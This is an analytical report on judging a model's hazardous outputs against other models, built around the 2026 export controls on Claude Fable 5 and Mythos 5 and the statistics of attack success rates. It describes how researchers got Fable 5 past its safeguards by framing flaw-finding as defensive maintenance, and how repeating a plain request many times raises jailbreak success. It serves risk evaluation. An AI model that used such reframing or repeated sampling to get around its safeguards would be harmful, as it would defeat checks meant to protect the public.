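# Comparing a model's hazardous outputs with those of other released models when deciding whether to restrict it

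## What a comparison with other models is meant to show

When developers, regulators, litigants and outside testers have to decide what to do about a dangerous answer from an AI model, they usually ask whether other models would have given the same one. They then use what they find to argue for opposite conclusions.

A developer may argue that restricting its model would achieve nothing because other models produce the same hazardous outputs. Anthropic made a similar argument in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), after the US government barred foreign nationals from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company wrote that other public models could find the same software flaws. Critics, by contrast, may argue that a model is defective because its rivals produce such outputs less often. A class action against xAI over sexualised images of real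 people made by its chatbot Grok makes roughly this argument. *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that one of the central allegations is that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, does not filter sexual and abusive content out of its training data, and that Grok could not have made the images with such filtering.

Both arguments can hold for the same model. A chatbot may have weaker protections than every competitor and still add little danger, because anyone determined enough can download a free model that produces the same hazardous outputs. Evidence for one argument does little to rebut the other, because the developer's is about what would change if the model were no longer available, while the critic's is about whether its maker took as much care as other makers did.

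### Models and deployed systems

A hazardous output is a response that would help someone cause serious harm or is itself harmful, such as a fake sexual image of a real person. Developers train their models to refuse requests for these outputs, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, while a narrow one works on only a few. Models differ considerably in how easily they can be jailbroken. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, reported that under one common jailbreak, Chinese developer DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

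Many developers add a safeguard classifier, a separate automated system that blocks requests or responses it classifies as dangerous. The deployed system is the model together with its classifiers, monitoring, account rules and settings, so two deployed systems can contain the same model. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model. Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 was released to a limited number of trusted partners with fewer protections. In a case like this, the question of what "the model" will produce has no single answer.

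Testers sometimes switch off the system-level safeguards around a model to measure the most it can do. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, did this with closed American models when comparing them with a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). This is a sensible way to compare abilities, but the scores are not a good guide to what a member of the public could get from each company's product, since the public versions have those safeguards on.

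Open-weight models complicate the comparison further because anyone can download their parameters, so the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw them. A user who hosts such a model can also get around its safeguards, as CAISI pointed out in its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and GLM's developer Z.AI, therefore recommends assessing hosted and open-weight models differently. An assessor can judge a hosted model as its provider runs it, but for an open-weight model should estimate the most that a well-resourced actor could extract by training it further. Anyone who compares a hosted model with an open one has to decide whether to compare them in ordinary use or in the worst case, and that choice may reverse the result.

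### The choice of comparator

The comparator is the model, tool or source against which someone compares a model's outputs. Disputes about whether a model is "more dangerous" are quite often really disputes about which comparator to use.

The most demanding baseline for a developer is no AI at all, meaning a person with a search engine and a library. Comparing a model with this baseline measures uplift, the improvement in a person's ability to do a harmful task when given the model. The comparison can also support a fuller estimate of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how much harm of a given type would occur without language models, using historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and then estimates how much the models add. This baseline has the advantage that it stays the same as models improve. It suits the question of whether AI has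 made a danger worse, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether to withdraw one particular model, because the other models would still be available.

A developer can instead compare a new model with its own previous one. This is the easiest comparison to run fairly, since the developer has full access to both and can test them in the same way. It shows what the new release changes, but not whether the old model was acceptable.

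A comparison with a rival's hosted model better reflects what a misuser would do next and what a court might regard as ordinary care. But the rival controls that model, and may soon tighten its classifiers or ban the accounts in question. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that companies may keep some of their protections confidential, so a developer can easily underestimate a competitor's safeguards and wrongly conclude that the hazardous output is readily available.

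That worry mostly disappears when the comparison is with the best open-weight model, because nobody can take back copies that people have downloaded. If that model matches the hosted one on the hazard in question, there is a firm limit to what restricting the hosted one can achieve. If it does not match yet, the restriction may delay access to the hazardous outputs, though for how long is uncertain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the closed frontier in general capability, but the gap on a specific hazard can be much narrower or much wider. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored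 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and other companies' leading open-weight models did about as well.

In mid-2026, open-weight models were far behind the strongest American models in offensive cyber work. UK AISI and CAISI ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, reached step 11 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16 and planned to publish as open weights by July 27, reached step 17. Claims about what is available elsewhere should therefore be dated, because the best open-weight comparator was on course to become noticeably stronger within about a month, though still well short of the frontier.

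People tend to forget to compare models with specialist software. Attackers have long had fuzzers, programs that throw malformed input at software until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing network defences. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reserves special attention for models that are more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". How effective a model is compared with those tools depends on the user. If a model duplicates what a fuzzer does, an expert may gain nothing from it, while a novice who could never have operated the fuzzer may gain a lot from the same output.

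A developer may find that a model's hazardous outputs differ little from those of rival models, while a critic finds that they differ greatly from what is available in a library. Both may have measured correctly. It would help if each said which comparator they used, but often they do not. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline is a world with only older technology or one that already contains the most dangerous models on the market.

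### Marginal risk

The risk a model adds to what already exists without it is usually called marginal risk. Other industries used the idea first. Williams and colleagues mention nuclear energy and transport, including a European transport principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In AI policy, the main source is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), written during a debate about whether companies should publish model weights at all.

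They complained that much of the evidence in that argument was incomplete. For instance, some researchers had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and others had replied that the same information was on the internet. Without an agreed baseline, the two sides could read the same output and reach opposite conclusions.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for analysing any one kind of misuse. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that already exists without open models, and the existing defences. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The analyst then asks how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties. The group checked seven published studies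 against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that those six could not by themselves show an increase in risk, not that they were wrong.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses the marginal risk of open models in two cases. It judges the risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had fuzzers and Metasploit, nobody had shown malicious users succeeding with open models, and defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems. It judges the risk considerable for fake sexual images. Photoshop had existed for decades, but an open model tuned to produce images of one specific person let people with no skill make them, and real cases had already occurred.

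The cyber verdict of "low" is from February 2024 and has aged. UK AISI and CAISI saw Kimi K3 complete an entire simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, against a weakly defended target with no active defenders. That is a different task from finding vulnerabilities, but repeating the "low" verdict today would probably require fresh evidence. The method still holds up well enough, since its answers were expected to change as models and defences did.

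The framework also allows for other baselines, including hypothetical ones. Someone deciding between publishing a model's weights and offering the same model through a controlled service should compare those two options, and should check how well the service's safeguards work before assuming it is safe. The framework also has stated limits that people who quote it often leave out. It does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, so it cannot settle a release decision. It covers only known kinds of misuse. It can show where several companies would need to act together but cannot make them do so.

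Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss marginal risk in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They define it as the risk that deploying or releasing any model adds beyond that "already posed by existing models or other technologies". They present it as one approach to open-weight releases, but warn that estimating it is complex and depends on context, and that a series of small increases, each acceptable alone, can compound into a large one. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models.

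### What happens when one model goes away

Marginal risk depends on the counterfactual baseline, which is what people could obtain or do if the model were not available.

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model called M, and 10% of them succeed, causing 100 harms. If the developer withdraws M, 800 of the 1,000 switch to another model that is just as useful to them, and 10% of those people succeed, causing 80 harms. Another 100 switch to a model half as effective, and 5% of them succeed, causing 5 harms. The last 100 give up. The total falls to 85, so withdrawing M prevents 15 of the 100 harms.

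In general, if N people want to misuse the model, p is their success rate with it, and a share s<sub>i</sub> of them would move to alternative i with success rate p<sub>i</sub>, then

harms prevented = N × (p − Σ s<sub>i</sub>p<sub>i</sub>)

which here is 1,000 × (0.10 − 0.085) = 15.

The developer of M can fairly say that most of the harm would have happened anyway, but not that restricting M achieves nothing, since it would prevent 15 harms. Whether that justifies the loss to M's legitimate users depends on what the harms are, because a 15% reduction could mean fifteen fewer stolen passwords or fifteen fewer poisonings. Absolute numbers matter too. In an example from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

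The effect of withdrawing M also depends on how easy it is to switch, even if every success rate stays the same. If the equally good model is open-weight and needs expensive hardware, so that 300 people move to it instead of 800, 100 still move to the weaker model, and 600 give up, harms fall to 35 and withdrawing M prevents 65. Tse and colleagues note that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which would stop many people from switching. But they also note that one professional team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for ordinary users, which would make switching possible for many of them.

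The effect of a withdrawal also depends on what other developers do. Suppose, with the original numbers, that the company behind the equally good model withdraws it as well. If its 800 users move to the weaker model, 900 people are now using a model with a 5% success rate, and harms drop from 85 to 45. The second withdrawal prevented 40 harms and the first prevented 15, although the two models were equally useful to misusers. If the companies had acted in the opposite order and people had switched in the same way, the two companies' figures would have been swapped. Each company can truthfully say that acting alone would do little, even though together they would prevent 55 harms. Restricting every such model could prevent up to 100, but probably fewer, because some people would fall back on search engines, specialist software or copies they had already downloaded.

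The calculation also treats the models as substitutes, but Williams and colleagues observe that two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either does alone. It also does not fit accidents, such as bad medical advice, because nobody looks for a replacement source of harm and the damage grows with the number of users.

Side-by-side testing provides only some of the formula's inputs, and only indirectly. Testers can measure how often each system gives a hazardous output, which is its attack success rate. But the 10% in the example is the share of people who go on to cause harm, and many who get a hazardous output will fail at a later step. The 800, the 100 and the 100 who give up depend on people, prices and other companies' decisions, so testers can't find these numbers by prompting the systems.

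## The 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic argued to US officials that other public models could produce the same outputs, but did not persuade them. The officials were worried about something this comparison did not measure.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two products share one model, but only Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, was open to the public. Mythos 5 went to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. When Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

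Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests it expected to be harmless. With this "safety margin", as Anthropic calls it, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers should reach only harmless tasks. The margin also causes many false alarms, which security professionals were already joking about on launch day.

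Two days later, on the evening of June 11, Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its cloud supplier, called administration officials about a report in which Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. White House officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, WIRED reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

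Accounts of what happened on Friday, June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat. Both accounts could be true if the early conversations were less formal than the call, but nobody has published a record of those conversations.

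The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It used export-control powers to require a licence before Anthropic supplied either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, according to the text quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*. That covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. The government seems to have intended this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official as saying that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the models would have to come offline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

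Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and on June 26 the Commerce Department let a limited set of trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again. By then, some agencies had cleared Fable 5, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

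### Amazon's report

Amazon's paper was not public in mid-June, as TechCrunch noted in *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026). Outsiders therefore had to rely on accounts from Anthropic and the few people who had read it.

The most detailed account came from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic had given her the paper privately and asked for her opinion, which she published as *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* on the website of her company, Luta Security. According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. The researchers then got Fable 5 to do similar work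 by presenting the task as ordinary defensive maintenance. After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested whether the flaws were gone.

Moussouris did not think this counted as a bypass. Software defenders have to find flaws, fix them and check the fixes, and she argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. Jeremy Kahn (2026) pointed out in Fortune that the same work is also useful to attackers, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. He added that the technique, as Moussouris described it, had not unlocked the model's most powerful abilities.

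Anthropic's description is slightly more serious than Moussouris's. It said that Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, had produced code demonstrating an exploit. A script that checks a repair often has to attempt the attack that the repair should stop, so Moussouris and Anthropic may be describing the same code. According to the website Parameter, a second outside reader, Andrew Morris of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, counted flaws in at least four applications and saw no sign that the researchers had turned them into working attack code. That account is hard to fully reconcile with Anthropic's mention of an exploit demonstration, unless Morris meant code closer to being usable in a real attack.

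### Anthropic's reproduction test

A reproduction test checks whether other models can produce a specific output that one model produced. Anthropic reported an early result in a statement on June 12, naming only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for comparison and adding that other models needed no bypass. It gave a fuller account on June 30, after reviewing the report with the government and Amazon.

The test had two parts. For finding the vulnerabilities, Anthropic reported that "many less capable models" could identify the same ones as Fable 5, and it named Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. For the single exploit demonstration, it reported that every model it tested could produce the same thing. It named eight:

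- Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, all from Anthropic
- GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI
- Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI

This is good evidence that the particular outputs in Amazon's report added little risk. Kimi K2.7 is the most important comparator because it is a Chinese model, and an American order to an American company does not affect its availability. The five Claude models matter less for the counterfactual baseline because the government could have restricted them with a second letter to the same company.

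Anthropic ran the test itself and had a strong interest in the result. Its announcement leaves out much that an outside tester would need, including the number of vulnerabilities, the number of attempts each model had, and whether the testers pointed the models to the right part of the code. Pointing them there would make a flaw much easier to find. According to the announcement, "every" model managed the exploit demonstration but only "many" found the vulnerabilities, so some models may have failed to find them.

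Haiku 4.5's success makes the exploit demonstration look harmless, because if a small, cheap model from the bottom of Anthropic's range can write the exploit, an attacker hardly needed Fable 5. But it also means that the task was too easy to distinguish strong models from weak ones. Amazon's researchers worked with known flaws and flaws they had planted, which makes results easy to check but gives an unusually capable model few chances to show abilities that weaker models lack.

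### The security experts' letter

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions. It had more than 40 signatories by the evening of June 14 and about 100 a day later, including people from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia. CyberScoop reported in *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that they considered Anthropic's Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good". They wrote that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Chinese models such as Kimi K2.7 could do what had alarmed the White House. They also argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers.

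The signatories work with these tools, so their judgement that such tasks are routine deserves weight, but they were not reporting a second reproduction test. Moussouris, who signed the letter, acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper. She took their willingness to sign anyway as a sign of how much defenders value the models. She may well be right, but their signatures can't confirm what the paper contained.

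The phrase "not uniquely good" also fits poorly with other statements by Stamos and Anthropic. Stamos told Axios, in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that the White House seemed to have been alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept, code that shows a flaw is real. He said that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn those into fully autonomous chains of attack, and that Amazon was not claiming to have made Fable 5 do so. Anthropic goes further and calls Mythos 5 more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If they are right, the model inside Fable 5 can do something that its rivals cannot, and keeping that ability from the public depends on the safeguards.

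### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, set out the administration's argument on X on June 13. As Tom's Hardware reported in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating the consumer product from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and by Sacks's account Amodei refused. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Sacks replied that it is hard not to take seriously a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon, and pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

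The argument does not depend on trusting the administration. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with no obvious stake in the dispute, made a version of it in its newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic had decided that the model without its safeguards was too great a cyber risk to release publicly. If people can easily jailbreak those safeguards, releasing Fable 5 could create much of that same risk. The argument depends heavily on this condition, but the NSA had told the White House that it believed the safeguards could be removed.

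There was also some reason to think the capability behind them was exceptional. Kahn noted that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. Michael Aaron Cody's opinion piece *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished one of them, the 32-step corporate attack, in one attempt out of ten, and that Mythos Preview did so more often. Senator Mark Warner recounted a general's statement that Mythos had broken into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. This claim needs more caution because the NSA issued no statement confirming it, as IBTimes UK pointed out in *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

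Cody accused the government of hypocrisy for leaving GPT-5.5 unrestricted when it could do the same work. An administration official had already told Axios that officials did not regard other models as national security threats because those models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could first harden its own systems. On this view, being able to find the same flaws was not enough to make GPT-5.5 a national security threat.

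The government's next actions are broadly consistent with that answer. In late June, OpenAI released its newer GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers after a government request, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 also returned before Fable 5 despite having weaker safeguards, but only to organisations that the government trusted. That makes sense if officials cared mostly about who could reach the model's full abilities.

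It is harder to explain why the original letter covered Mythos 5. Its users were already vetted and did not need a jailbreak, and Mowshowitz complained that including it stopped defensive work for no reason. The news site Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which may explain the decision. Anthropic said that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

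The administration also objected to how Anthropic behaved. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source said the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. According to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Politico reported that officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of begging.

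This complaint can be valid even if Anthropic was right about the outputs. When a government agency warns that a safeguard may have failed, pausing for a few days has drawbacks, but so does wrongly dismissing the warning, and the developer is poorly placed to be the only judge. Mowshowitz thought the jailbreak claim was nonsense, but argued that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and objected afterwards, because a future request might have a better basis.

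Anthropic had reasons for refusing. A source close to the company said it had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection. By June 12 it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It believed that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling models over them would therefore stop nearly all releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Warner, who favours tighter scrutiny of AI, also criticised the lack of clear rules.

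### Outputs and capabilities

Anthropic and the administration were mostly comparing different things. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 12 Anthropic maintained that other available models could easily do what the jailbreak had achieved, while officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic was comparing the outputs in Amazon's report with other models' outputs, whereas the officials were comparing the model behind Fable 5's safeguards with the models behind other developers' safeguards.

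Both comparisons can be correct. There is fairly good evidence that Kimi K2.7 and GPT-5.5 could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, and that Mythos 5 could carry out attacks that those models could manage only occasionally or not at all. The disagreement was about whether the bypass let users of Fable 5 carry out such attacks. If someone could use it to get Fable 5 to build a complete attack on a well-defended system, the first few outputs were harmless only by luck, but if it allowed only finding and repairing ordinary flaws, the underlying model's power was irrelevant because the bypass gave no access to it.

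Mowshowitz discusses an analogy that people used to defend the government. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the zookeeper should worry about the escape rather than the flowers. He thought the principle was good in general but did not fit Fable 5, because he did not believe the bear had left the cage. Anthropic similarly classed the bypass as minor, meaning that it had reached only into the safety margin, and reported that thousands of hours of testing before release had produced no universal jailbreak.

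Mowshowitz proposed an experiment to test whether Fable 5 with the bypass helps attackers more than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 does. The target would be real, unpatched software in which Mythos has found a vulnerability and built an exploit, and in which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have failed to. People who do not know where the flaw is would attack the software, some using Fable 5 and the bypass and others using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

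This is a much better test of the government's claim than reproducing Amazon's outputs with other models, because it uses tasks on which the models are known to differ. Even one clear success for Fable 5 would show that the bypass could reach capabilities the other models lacked. Repeated failures would be encouraging, particularly if the testers were skilled and had plenty of time, but they would be less conclusive because someone more skilled or patient might still succeed.

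The government may have run something like it. A US official told Axios that the government conducted its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, but gave no results. The NSA believed the guardrails could be removed, but the public hasn't been told what the agency tried, how far it got, or whether it relied only on Amazon's evidence. An agency may have good reasons to keep such details secret, but without them outsiders can't tell whether the NSA saw Fable 5 perform at the level of Mythos 5 or inferred that it could.

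### How much a few reproduced outputs can show

Anthropic's test could still bear on the government's worry if the outputs in Amazon's report were a fair sample of everything the bypass could unlock. But a small sample could miss many exceptions.

Suppose testers draw five outputs at random from all the hazardous outputs a jailbreak makes possible, and other models reproduce all five. If those models could reproduce only 55% of all such outputs, the chance of this result would be 0.55<sup>5</sup>, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the share that other models can't reproduce is no higher than about 45%.

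In general, if other models reproduce all n outputs in a random sample, the highest unreproducible share u that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − u)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

With 60 out of 60 outputs reproduced, the limit falls to about 5%, and lowering it to 1% takes roughly 300 out of 300. With a single output, such as one exploit demonstration, the limit is 95%, which is almost no information. Eight models reproduced the demonstration, which is good evidence about that output but very little about the others, because the limit depends on how many different outputs the testers checked.

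These numbers are illustrative. On June 12, Anthropic mentioned "a small number" of vulnerabilities, and it has not said how many it checked. More importantly, the real outputs were not a random sample, so the formula does not strictly apply, and the true uncertainty could be larger or smaller.

It could be larger because Amazon's researchers chose code with known or planted flaws, which are probably easier for any model to find than the undiscovered ones a serious attacker would want. Other models would then do better on the sample than on the hazardous outputs that matter most. But the researchers were also trying to show that the safeguards had failed, and people trying to show that tend to report the most alarming thing they find. If Haiku 4.5 could produce even their most alarming output, that is more reassuring than if it could produce one picked at random. How reassuring it is depends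 on how hard the researchers tried to get something worse, which is not publicly known.

The range of tasks the bypass can unlock also matters. If it works only for finding and repairing flaws in code the user supplies, there are few kinds of output to sample, and a handful of examples may represent them reasonably well. The same handful represents very little if the bypass works for cyber tasks in general. Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was narrow is therefore as important to its case as the reproduction test, and the claim rests on separate evidence.

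A low limit would also be insufficient, because the formula counts outputs without weighting them by how much harm each could do. A jailbreak might produce 95 routine bug reports that any model could write and five complete attacks on a power grid that no other model could. It would be true that 95% of its outputs were available elsewhere, but that figure would not reflect the danger of the other five.

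### The new classifier and the government's tests

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back online after training a new safeguard classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the fix, at least for this technique, but right about the effect on defenders. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Moussouris complained in *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders do this work every day.

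The 99% figure covers one known technique and does not measure how well the classifier would handle a bypass that works differently. Anthropic has not published the test cases behind the figure, so it is unclear how much they varied. The figure also does not change the result of the reproduction test, since the other models can presumably still find the same flaws.

When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request now goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had said could identify the same vulnerabilities. Some users may therefore get much the same answer from the weaker model. If the danger lay in the outputs that Amazon reported, this fix does little to reduce it. The fix makes more sense as a response to the government's concern, because it moves borderline requests away from the model with exceptional capabilities, even if other models can answer them.

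Government testers influenced the repair, but the public has mostly learned of their findings second-hand. Anthropic wrote that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios, however, that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and required more. Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were stronger than anyone else's but still weaker than the agencies wanted for this model. Neither account included numbers, so it is impossible to say how much stronger the final version was than the one the government had forced offline.

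## When two attack success rates can be compared

Anthropic's reproduction test showed that other models could produce certain outputs, but not how often they would. People who claim that one system is less safe than its rivals need to know how often, and they usually cite attack success rates. To measure this rate, testers send a system a set of harmful requests, and a judge (a person or, increasingly, another program) decides which answers count as harmful. The rate is the share of requests that got a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025) that comparing these rates often can't support the conclusions people draw, even when the counts are correct.

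### What a rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use an analogy with medical trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Doctors use these figures to predict how future patients will do, so they treat each one as an estimate of an underlying probability.

An attack success rate estimates a probability that depends on the threat model. The threat model has three parts: the success criteria, which define a harmful answer; the distribution of harmful requests, meaning which requests attackers make and how often; and the attacker's conditions, such as access, resources and knowledge. Testers who change any of these are estimating a different probability, even if the system is the same.

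A fair comparison of two attack success rates has two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the probabilities the rates are meant to estimate. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails this requirement, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its probability.

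Testing more requests reduces chance error, which is often large, but does not help meet either requirement. *GuidedBench* (2025) calculated that with 200 test requests, the 95% confidence interval around a rate was about 6 percentage points wide on average. With 50 requests, the interval around a measured rate of 50% runs from roughly 36% to 64%.

### Repeated attempts

Many systems answer the same request differently each time, so an attacker can simply ask again. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

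1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>

In a published comparison of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B, researchers reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack and 0.31 for an established one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new attack had generated 392 answers per request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the old attack had generated only one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time. The two rates were estimates of different things, so they could not show which attack was better.

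The number of attempts also changes how two models compare. Suppose one model complies with any given harmful request on 1% of attempts and another on 5%.

| Attempts per request | 1% model | 5% model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% |

The second model's attack success rate is five times the first's after one attempt, but only about 1.6 times after a hundred. Both ratios are correct. The one-attempt ratio is more relevant to people who ask once and give up, and the hundred-attempt ratio to an attacker who automates repeated attempts. A company that bans accounts after a few flagged requests can keep attackers closer to the one-attempt rates, but nobody can do this for an open-weight model. The comparison becomes misleading when testers give the models different numbers of attempts. If they try the safer model a hundred times and the other once, the safer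 one scores 63% and the more dangerous one 5%.

The formula applies to one request at a time, and testers can't safely apply it to an average. If one model has a 1% chance of complying with any request on each attempt, and another always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the rest, both score 1% on a single attempt. After a hundred attempts at each request, the first scores 63% and the second still scores 1%. Feng, Liu and colleagues show in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) that such differences matter in practice. Of two attacks they tested on GPT-4.1-mini, the one with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher rate by the fifteenth.

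Repeating a plain request can work about as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. At least one answer was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The earlier study had reported success rates of 31% for a single plain attempt and 88% for its best jailbreak, with most of the others below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of those jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of tries.

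The 83% result came from a setting that makes the model's answers unusually random. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues used an ordinary setting in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers when they sent it 50 plain requests once each. When they sent each request 100 times, their strictest automated judge flagged at least one answer as harmful for 50% of the requests, and one of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put the figure at about 42%.

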